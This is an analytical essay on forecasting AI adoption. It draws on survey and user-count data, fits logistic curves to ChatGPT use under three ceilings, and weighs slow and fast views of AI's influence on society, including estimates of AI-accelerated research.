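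Epoch AI's polls have changed more. A pollster other than Ipsos ran the first wave, an online survey in late 2025 weighted to represent registered voters. *Polling on AI usage* (2025) reports that 3,382 of the 5,660 participants (60 percent before weighting) had used an AI service in the past week. Three months later, the Ipsos poll found 50 percent. AI use almost certainly did not fall by a sixth that winter. People who answer online surveys and are registered to vote are probably more likely than other adults to use AI.

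The questions about how intensively people used AI also changed. According to Epoch AI's *Polling the Public on AI Usage*, the first questionnaire asked how many messages people had sent to a chatbot in the past seven days, while the March poll asked on how many days they had used AI.

For the July 2026 wave, Ipsos (2026) contacted 1,747 adults but kept only the 1,103 who had jobs and passed its quality checks. The March figure for near-daily use, 8 percent, covers all adults, while the July figure, 19 percent, leaves out pensioners, most of whom don't use chatbots. Some of the increase may be real, but we can't tell how much from these two figures.

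In October the highest answer option changed from six or seven days a week to "5 or more days". Someone who uses ChatGPT only on working days would now move into the top group without using it more often. The October edition of Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that the changes may affect how people report their use. It also describes that wave as the first in a monthly tracker that will repeat the same core questions. If Epoch AI keeps to this plan, forecasters will have a consistent monthly series for American adults, but it will begin almost four years after ChatGPT's release.

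### AI use at work

Gallup already has a more consistent series. Every quarter it asks more than 20,000 American employees how often they use AI in their jobs. The figures below come from three of its reports, all by Kemp: *AI Use at Work Rises* (2025), *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026) and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026).

| Quarter | At least a few times a year | At least a few times a week | Daily |
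|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| Third, 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| First, 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Second, 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |

In one year, the share of employees who use AI at all grew by 30 percent, the share who use it at least a few times a week by 58 percent, and the share who use it daily by 88 percent. Fitting an S-curve to each of these measures would give three different curves. Growth in the share who use AI at all has slowed from five percentage points in a quarter to two, while daily use has kept rising at about the same pace. Daily use of search engines also kept growing long after most people had tried them.

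Other surveys of workers give lower figures than Gallup's. The GenAI Adoption Tracker found that 45.2 percent of workers aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7 percent six months earlier (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). Pew found that 38 percent of employed adults used chatbots for work in February, when Gallup found 50 percent using AI. One would expect Gallup's figure to be higher because its question covers every kind of AI and counts people who use it only a few times a year.

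Nearly half of workers had adopted generative AI, but the tracker estimates that it was used for only 6.3 percent of all working hours in May. It also estimates that the time saved was equal to 2.2 percent of all working hours.

### OpenAI's user counts

OpenAI's worldwide counts of weekly ChatGPT users have kept the same name throughout. Epoch AI collected press reports of 110 million users in January 2024, 350 million in December 2024 and 500 million in April 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI announced more than 900 million, according to DoNews.

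ChatGPT's growth then seemed to slow. Hess reported in late July that its user count was still just short of 1 billion, up about 11 percent in five months after rising 80 percent in the previous ten. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) cites American media reports that attributed the slowdown to growing competition.

A forecaster could have used a logistic model to estimate a ceiling from these figures. If N is the number of weekly users and K is the ceiling, the model has the gap between 1/N and 1/K shrink by the same proportion every month, so three observations are enough to find K. The counts for April 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 give a ceiling of about 1.1 billion weekly users.

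ChatGPT passed the ceiling implied by its summer figures within two months. On September 29, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. That count might have included users of other OpenAI products, but in early December the company reported more than 1.2 billion for ChatGPT alone. The start of the school year may have contributed to the growth. Rounding makes the exact ceiling unreliable, but any reasonable reading of the summer figures would have suggested that growth was nearly over.

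The December figure doesn't show whether growth has stalled again, because "more than 1.2 billion" is consistent with either almost no growth since September or a good deal of it. Companies tend to announce round numbers when they pass them, so their counts are published irregularly and give little information about the months in between.

The share of ChatGPT users who pay has also changed direction. It fell from 5.5 percent in January 2024 to 4 percent in April 2025, because the number of free users was growing faster. By December 2026 it had risen to about 8 percent, or more than 100 million paying users. A forecast that extended the earlier decline would have missed this fivefold increase in paying users.

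### Forecasts and later figures

eMarketer, whose forecasts of internet use in 2020 were too low, made one of the first forecasts for generative AI. In 2023 it predicted 77.8 million American users in 2024, or about 29 percent of the number of adults. Pew's 33 percent for August 2024 amounts to nearly 90 million adults who had ever used a chatbot. Some of them had surely stopped by then, so the number of current users was lower and the forecast was probably close. It was a good result for a forecast from the first year after ChatGPT's release, though it only had to look about a year ahead.

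In 2026 eMarketer forecast that 189.3 million Americans would use AI by 2030, equal to about 70 percent of today's adults. The growth this implies depends on which survey is used for current use. Pew's figure of 49 percent is about 132 million adults, which leaves 57 million to gain in four years. Edison estimated that 175.5 million adults already used AI every week in May 2026, which leaves only 14 million. The gap between the two surveys, about 43 million adults, is equal to roughly three quarters of the growth implied by Pew's figure.

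In July 2025, Epoch AI forecast business adoption of AI by fitting an S-curve to Ramp's data on which firms pay for AI, adjusted to match the mix of industries in the American economy. The share of firms paying for AI was then approaching 40 percent, and the fit, which Epoch AI called naive, projected about 80 percent by 2028.

So far the forecast is on course. A smooth path from just under 40 percent to 80 percent would pass roughly 50 percent in early 2026. Ramp's figure for March 2026 was close to that, since it was more than two and a half times the Census Bureau's, which had been about 18 percent at the end of 2025. But a curve with a ceiling of 60 percent could also have passed through 50 percent that spring. The forecast for 2028 can't be tested with the data so far because it depends on how adoption changes above 50 percent.

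The same Epoch AI article extended the trend in how quickly earlier household technologies, from electricity to the microwave, had spread. For a technology released in 2022, the trend implied 10 percent adoption after about 8 years, 30 percent after 10.5, 50 percent after 12 and 70 percent after 13. Epoch AI argued that ChatGPT was already far ahead of this baseline.

Epoch AI estimated that 10 percent of Americans used ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its release, and 30 percent about six months later, in the spring of 2025. The second estimate looks too high. Pew found in February and March 2025 that only 34 percent of adults had ever used ChatGPT, so for the estimate to be right, nearly nine in ten of them would have had to be using it weekly soon afterwards. A year later, Ipsos still found only 31 percent of adults using it weekly. Epoch AI based its estimates on the American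 share of visits to ChatGPT's website, which overstates the number of American users if Americans visit more often than other users.

Even with the later date, ChatGPT reached 30 percent in about 3.3 years, while the trend implied 10.5. Chatbots as a group reached 49 percent in 3.2 years, compared with an implied 12 years to reach 50 percent. The baseline was much too slow even though it left out technologies that never became widespread, which should have made it too fast.

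The most likely reason is the choice of earlier technologies for comparison. Most of them were machines that a household had to buy, and some needed wires to the house. ChatGPT was free and ran on phones and computers that most people already owned. This made early adoption faster, but it doesn't follow that ChatGPT will eventually reach a larger share of people, because a free product is as easy to ignore as it is to try.

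| Forecast or target | Predicted | Closest later figure |
|---|---|---|
| eMarketer, 2023 | 77.8 million US users in 2024 | nearly 90 million adults had ever used a chatbot |
| OpenAI's internal target | 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025 | reached about seven months late |
| Trend in household technologies | 30% after 10.5 years | 31% used ChatGPT weekly after 3.3 years |
| S-curve for businesses, 2025 | about 80% paying for AI by 2028 | close to half in March 2026 |
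| eMarketer, 2026 | 189.3 million US users by 2030 | 132 to 176 million in 2026 |

Only the first two forecasts were for dates that have passed, and both were short-range. The Express Tribune gives the deadline for OpenAI's goal as early 2026 instead of the end of 2025, which would make the miss somewhat smaller. Because staff could work towards the goal, it is weaker evidence about forecasting than eMarketer's estimate.

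### Three ceilings for ChatGPT

Pew's figures for ChatGPT are the longest survey series on a single chatbot, with four observations over two and a half years. They are enough to fit a logistic curve, but the curve provides little information about what share of people will eventually use ChatGPT.

The straight-line method that Dediu used for the internet works with any ceiling K. If adoption y follows a logistic curve, then

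ln(y/(K − y))

rises by the same amount every year. The table applies this to Pew's series with three different ceilings. For example, with 44 percent using ChatGPT and a ceiling of 60 percent, the value is ln(44/16), or 1.01.

| Survey | Share using ChatGPT | K = 60% | K = 80% | K = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 18% | −0.85 | −1.24 | −1.52 |
| February–March 2024 | 23% | −0.48 | −0.91 | −1.21 |
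| February–March 2025 | 34% | 0.27 | −0.30 | −0.66 |
| February 2026 | 44% | 1.01 | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| Rise per year | | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| R² of the straight line | | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

All three columns are nearly straight lines. When converted back into percentages, each fitted curve comes within one percentage point of all four surveys, which is less than the surveys' margin of error. The curves with lower ceilings have faster growth rates.

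The curves give similar forecasts for the near future and very different ones after that.

| Ceiling | Fastest growth | Reaches 50% | February 2027 | February 2028 | Reaches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | autumn 2024 | late December 2026 | 51% | 55% | never |
| 80% | autumn 2025 | late August 2026 | 55% | 63% | March 2029 |
| 100% | summer 2026 | late July 2026 | 57% | 69% | April 2028 |

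The three curves reach 50 percent within five months of one another, but one reaches 70 percent about two years after the last survey, another after about three years, and the third never does. A school system that wanted to know whether half of parents would soon use ChatGPT could have relied on any of the curves, but they would be almost useless to a company planning a service that becomes profitable only once 70 percent of adults use ChatGPT.

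A survey in early 2027 with a margin of error of about 1.6 points could probably distinguish a curve with a ceiling of 60 percent from one with a ceiling of 100 percent, but not 80 from 100. If Pew asked the same question in February 2028, the differences between all three curves would be clear.

The 2026 rewording could reverse the ranking of the three ceilings, because it affects only the last observation. If 3 percent of adults had tried ChatGPT and given it up, the old question would have found 47 percent instead of 44, which is a plausible difference. R² would then be 0.9998 for a ceiling of 100 percent and 0.988 for a ceiling of 60 percent, and the highest ceiling would have the best fit of the three instead of the worst.

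Curves of other shapes would fit four points just as well, so the range of possible dates is wider than the table shows. For chatbots as a group, Pew has only two observations, 33 and 49 percent. A logistic curve with any ceiling above 49 percent can be fitted exactly to both.

In February 2026, only about 5 percent of adults used other chatbots but not ChatGPT, so the share using any chatbot was close to the share using ChatGPT. But total chatbot use could keep rising after ChatGPT's growth ends if competitors win over more of the people who don't yet use chatbots.

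### What non-users expect

The growth figures can't establish how many people will eventually adopt chatbots, so it makes sense to ask those who haven't. Gottfried and colleagues asked non-users how likely they were to use a chatbot in the next 12 months. About 5 percent said they were very or extremely likely to, 16 percent somewhat likely, 27 percent not too likely and 40 percent not at all likely. Most of the rest were unsure.

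Non-users made up 51 percent of adults. If everyone who said they were at least somewhat likely to start using chatbots did so, and nobody stopped, use would rise by 10 or 11 points, to about 60 percent, by February 2027. That is probably too high, since people tend to overstate what they will adopt.

The answers also suggest possible ceilings on adoption. If everyone eventually used chatbots except the people who said they were "not at all likely" to start, the ceiling would be about 80 percent. If those who were "not too likely" also stayed away, it would be about 66 percent. Two thirds of adults under 30 already use chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those aged 65 and over.

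Between 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT use rose in every age group except adults under 30. Use in that group may be approaching its ceiling, or some young adults may have chosen other chatbots. The survey question's new wording could also have hidden some growth if more of them had tried ChatGPT and then stopped using it.

Some of non-users' reasons for avoiding chatbots look more lasting than others. Sixty percent gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54 percent concern about their personal information, 45 percent distrust of the answers and 29 percent not knowing how to use a chatbot. Training or a simpler product could remove the last of these fairly quickly, and more accurate chatbots might win over some of the people who distrust the answers. Lack of interest is harder to judge, because it may only mean that people have not yet seen a use they care about.

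Such refusals don't always last. Most dial-up users told Pew in 2005 that they didn't want broadband, but the share of adults who had it at home doubled within about five years.

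## What reach implies for when AI influences society

When AI starts to change society, and by how much, depends on how many people use it, how often they use it, which decisions they bring to it, and how much its answers change what they do. Forecasters who knew how many of today's non-users would take up chatbots would therefore still not know the timing or size of AI's effect on society.

### From users to changed decisions

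These quantities form a chain, and multiplying them gives a rough measure of influence:

changed decisions per week = users × questions per user × share of questions about a decision × share of those answers that change the decision

The table applies this to three imaginary countries with 100 million adults each.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 60 million | 60 million | 20 million |
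| Questions per user per week | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Share about a decision | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those answers that change it | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Changed decisions per week | 300,000 | 72 million | 24 million |

Countries A and B have the same reach, but chatbots change 240 times as many decisions in B as in A. Country C has a third as many users as A but 80 times as many changed decisions. A survey that measured only whether people used a chatbot would rank A equal to B and far ahead of C.

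The formula is crude because it counts choosing a restaurant the same as choosing a cancer treatment, and because it relies on averages, which give too low a total when the heaviest users are also the most trusting. Suppose one person asks about one decision a week and changes course 10 percent of the time, while another asks about 39 and changes course 50 percent of the time. Their averages are 20 decisions and 30 percent, so the formula gives 12 changed decisions a week between them, when the actual number is nearly 20.

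Chatbots reach similar shares of American men and women, but the two groups use them differently. In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 50 percent of men and 47 percent of women used chatbots, compared with an 11-point gap two years earlier, and identical shares used ChatGPT. But 27 percent of men used a chatbot daily, compared with 20 percent of women, and 35 percent of men said chatbots helped their productivity, compared with 25 percent of women. A forecaster who followed only the share of people using chatbots would have concluded that the difference between men and women had disappeared.

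AI's influence depends heavily on which decisions people bring to it, as its use in medicine shows. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, including those who used it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

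### The case for slow influence

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its capabilities improve quickly. They argue that a research breakthrough speeds up only the invention of new methods. Companies then have to build products with those methods, people have to decide to use the products, and firms, professions and laws may have to change before the products make much difference.

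Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence on chatbots is a study that found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Because most used it infrequently, it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Assuming that AI makes an assisted hour 25 percent more productive, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that this use raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

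The same study found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which only 20 percent of adults had adopted after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive while chatbots are free to try, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent on each. They suggest that generative AI may have spread more slowly when measured in hours of use.

The GenAI Adoption Tracker's estimate for May 2026 is that workers spent 6.3 percent of working hours using AI, nearly twice the top of the 2024 range. If the two estimates are comparable, that share is rising quickly, though from a low base.

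Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or harm a child. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect an infection. Hospitals that have seen such failures have good reason to test the next tool slowly.

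The best-known precedent is factory electrification. The economic historian Paul David found that electric power brought little measurable productivity gain for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened in 1882. Factory owners who simply switched to electricity saw few benefits. As Narayanan and Kapoor recount, the gains came after owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Each industry had to work out these changes by experiment.

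An S-curve fitted to the share of factories with electric power could have been accurate every year without predicting when productivity would rise. Similarly, a firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else may gain little, although a survey will count it as an adopter.

Countries can also differ in how much they use a technology long after all of them have it. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied the spread of technologies over two centuries. They found that poor countries' delay in adopting new technologies after rich countries shrank, but the gap in how intensively countries used them after adoption widened. If AI follows this pattern, chatbots could soon reach every country while most of their economic effect stays in rich ones.

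AI tools can also be widely used without having the effect that experts predicted. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon outperform them. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. AI hasn't replaced the clinic's radiologists, but it may have changed how they work quite a lot.

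### The case for fast influence

A factory owner in 1900 who wanted electric power had to pay for wiring, motors and eventually a new building. Chatbots run on phones and computers that most people already own, so a company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready.

Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in the 1990s people had to wait for computers to become affordable, connections to speed up and useful websites to appear, and they learned to use the internet along the way. AI users don't have to wait for any of this, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that has made AI spread only slightly faster, because people still need time to change their habits and organizations need longer.

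One of their own examples suggests a larger effect. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. With GPT-5, ChatGPT began to choose the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically, without users having to learn anything or the number of users having to change. The 1 percent figure is good evidence that people are slow to explore new features, but the later rise shows that a company can sometimes remove the need to explore them.

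With electricity, most of the reorganization had to happen inside each factory. AI companies can make some of the equivalent changes themselves and send them to everyone as an update. This works best for tasks that one person does alone, such as drafting a letter, and much less well for tasks that depend on several departments, a regulator or a union agreement.

Individuals can also use AI tools without waiting for slow institutions to adopt them. A patient can ask ChatGPT about symptoms at home even if their hospital is too cautious to install an AI tool. No more than a quarter of American adults report using chatbots for medical advice, which is less common than using them to search for information. But this advice could influence treatment years before hospitals change their procedures.

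AI is also becoming more capable while people adopt it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models at first had trouble beating *Slay the Spire*, a difficult strategy video game, but six months later they won more than 90 percent of their runs at its basic difficulty. Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate the organization.

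A game has clear rules and a score, and a model can play it repeatedly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work, and Epoch AI's two results fit that pattern. Still, "not yet" describes the models of October 2026. A worker who found a chatbot useless for a task in 2024 may find that it can do the task now, so past disappointment is weak evidence about future use.

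*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, concedes that organizations change slowly but says Narayanan and Kapoor use this to play down AI's impact. That seems unfair, since they compare AI with electricity. The two sides disagree mainly about how long the later links in the chain will take, and all three S-curves that fit Pew's figures for ChatGPT are compatible with either view.

### Meeting AI without choosing it

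User counts leave out people who encounter AI while doing something they already did, such as searching the web. Sixty percent of American adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they read the AI summaries above search results, 30 percent said they didn't, and 10 percent weren't sure. Since 49 percent use chatbots, at least 11 percent of adults read AI summaries without using a chatbot.

Many people also think they encounter AI more often than they use chatbots. Nearly four in ten adults say they interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 16 percent use chatbots that often. More than half of those who report such frequent contact must therefore encounter AI mostly in other ways, such as through search engines or smart speakers, which about a third of adults own.

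Models of technology diffusion forecast exposure poorly when a company adds AI to a product people already use. These models describe people who decide individually whether to adopt a technology, partly by copying one another. When a search engine adds AI summaries, its users get them whether or not they want them, so exposure can jump within weeks and then stay flat until the company changes the product again. A forecaster would therefore learn more from the company's plans than from last year's growth rate.

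Seeing an AI search summary probably influences people less, on average, than talking with a chatbot about a decision they care about. But search summaries reach people who don't trust chatbots or have no interest in them, and a small effect could add up over a very large number of searches. Pew asked whether people read the summaries, not whether they acted on them, so its survey can't show how large the effect is.

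People also read text that someone else wrote with AI. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how common such text was in four kinds of documents. The method estimates the share of AI-written or heavily AI-edited text in a whole collection without classifying individual documents.

| Type of text | Estimate in 2023 | Estimate in 2024 |
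|---|---|---|
| Complaints to a US financial regulator | 15.3% (August) | 17.7% (August) |
| Company press releases on Newswire | 24.3% (December) | 23.8% (September) |
| United Nations press releases | 10.1% (third quarter) | 13.7% (third quarter) |

The fourth kind was job advertisements on LinkedIn. AI had written or changed about 3 to 4 percent of the text in the full sample, but 10 to 15 percent in ads for some types of job at small firms founded after 2015. The data end in October 2023.

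At shares like these, nearly everyone who reads such documents can end up reading AI-written text. If AI wrote 24 percent of the text in a set of equally long press releases, at least 24 percent of the releases must contain some of it. Someone who reads ten at random then has at least a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.76¹⁰) of reading AI-written text, even if they have never used a chatbot.

In all four kinds of document, the estimated share rose quickly in 2023 and then grew slowly or stopped growing. Liang and colleagues give two possible explanations. The writers most willing to use AI may all have adopted it by then, or newer models may produce text that the method can no longer tell from human writing. In the second case, the method would miss some AI use, as clickstream panels do.

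A moderate drop in the method's ability to detect AI text could hide a lot of growth. The method wrongly flagged about 1.5 percent of complaint text before ChatGPT existed. Subtracting that error leaves an estimated share that rose from 13.8 to 16.2 percent in a year. If the true share had doubled over that year, a loss of about 40 percent of the method's detection ability would have produced the same figures.

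ChatGPT's weekly users tripled between January and December 2024, while the estimate for Newswire stayed flat for most of that year, which suggests that detection was failing. But part of the plateau may be real, because growth in visits to ChatGPT's website had also paused between April 2023 and April 2024, and many of the new users in 2024 had no reason to write a press release. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing the method on text they had generated with each new model and correcting the estimates for what it missed.

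### Influence through a few users

AI could also change society through very few people. If 5,000 researchers used AI to build much better AI, they would make up about 0.002 percent of American adults, too few for an adoption survey to detect.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, make the strongest recent claim of this kind. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they forecast on November 10 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They define this as roughly the point where an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

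Their most important evidence was a study of the AI company Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It found that the combined score of Anthropic's models on a set of tests rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that, or 1.9 times as fast (95 percent interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

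METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speedup. The total increase is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80 percent of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues based their forecast on this figure.

Both numbers behind the estimate of AI's contribution are uncertain. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. At the low end, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at only 8 percent. METR also judged that faster growth in computing power could not explain the speedup, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this.

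The forecast also changed quickly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published that August, three members of the group shortened their timelines only slightly. They based that update partly on how much AI speeds up software engineers, and even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup as large as the one they inferred in November. The group concluded that the models had badly underestimated the pace of change, but the other possibility is that METR's estimate is too high.

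The group's earlier record is mixed. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, made numerical predictions about AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and by July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate to about 75 percent. The scenario was too fast on these measures, but much closer than most people would have expected when it appeared.

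Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reached a more cautious conclusion about the company's own work, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the research were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. Automating one part of a project does not necessarily speed up the whole by much. If coding takes 30 percent of a project's time and AI makes it three times as fast, the project still takes 80 percent as long as before, because the other 70 percent of the work is no faster.

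The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements may not conflict, because AI can help with many stages of research before anyone can measure a faster overall pace. But an interview about a company's recent success is weaker evidence than a formal assessment. Google's finding also doesn't refute METR's estimate, because METR studied a different company.

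We can't tell from the public adoption curve who is right, because all three S-curves for ChatGPT put its use at a little over half of American adults in early 2027, whether or not a company has automated its research by then.

Automated research would still have to go through the slow steps that Narayanan and Kapoor describe before it changed most workplaces. They doubt that AI can overcome these obstacles by improving its own design, though they say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Much better models could reach existing users through an ordinary update. These models could also influence society through a few customers, for example by discovering a drug or finding a flaw in widely used software. The people affected would never appear in a count of AI users.

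### Which dates an adoption curve can inform

Adoption curves are useful for judging claims that depend on a certain share of people using AI themselves. A city can't close its telephone helpline and rely on a chatbot while 40 percent of residents refuse to use one, so whether it can ever do this depends on where adoption levels off. For 70 percent of American adults to be using ChatGPT by the end of 2027, use would have to grow faster than in the steepest of the three fitted curves.

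Reach limits AI's economic effects but does not determine them. Dividing the GenAI Adoption Tracker's 6.3 percent of working hours by the 45 percent of workers who used generative AI suggests that users relied on it for about 14 percent of their working time. If every worker used it that much, it would assist about 14 percent of all working hours. With the 25 percent gain per assisted hour that Narayanan and Kapoor's figures imply, productivity would be about 3.5 percent higher than without AI. Forecasting a 10 percent gain therefore requires assuming that people will use AI for more of their work or gain more from each assisted hour, even if every worker adopts it.

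| Claim about timing | Help from an adoption curve | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half of adults will use a given chatbot next year | Considerable | Surveys that keep the same wording |
| AI will raise productivity by 10 percent by 2035 | An upper limit at most | Assisted hours, time saved, reorganized workplaces |
| AI will change how doctors treat patients | Little | Trials with doctors working on realistic cases |
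| Most people will read AI-written text every day | Almost none | Samples of text and browsing records |
| AI will automate AI research in 2027 | None | The pace of research inside AI companies |

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend testing AI with professionals in realistic conditions, which directly measures how much it helps them in their work. Such studies have usually found that the benefits are modest and that AI assists professionals more than it replaces them. These results go out of date as models improve, so researchers would have to repeat the same study every year or so to learn how fast the benefit is growing.

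Productivity statistics measure the economic result, but they may come too late to be much use as a warning. In David's history, productivity barely changed for decades while electricity spread. An earlier sign would be the share of firms that have redesigned jobs or whole processes around AI, since redesign is what eventually raised productivity in factories. Researchers could survey firms on whether they use AI and which tasks they have reassigned, merged or dropped because of it.

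When AI influences society through a few users, the most relevant data belong to the AI companies. Outsiders can test released models on real work, as Epoch AI did, but they can't see how much faster a company's research is moving unless the company gives them access. METR had that access for 11 weeks, but readers of its public report still can't check the evidence on computing power.
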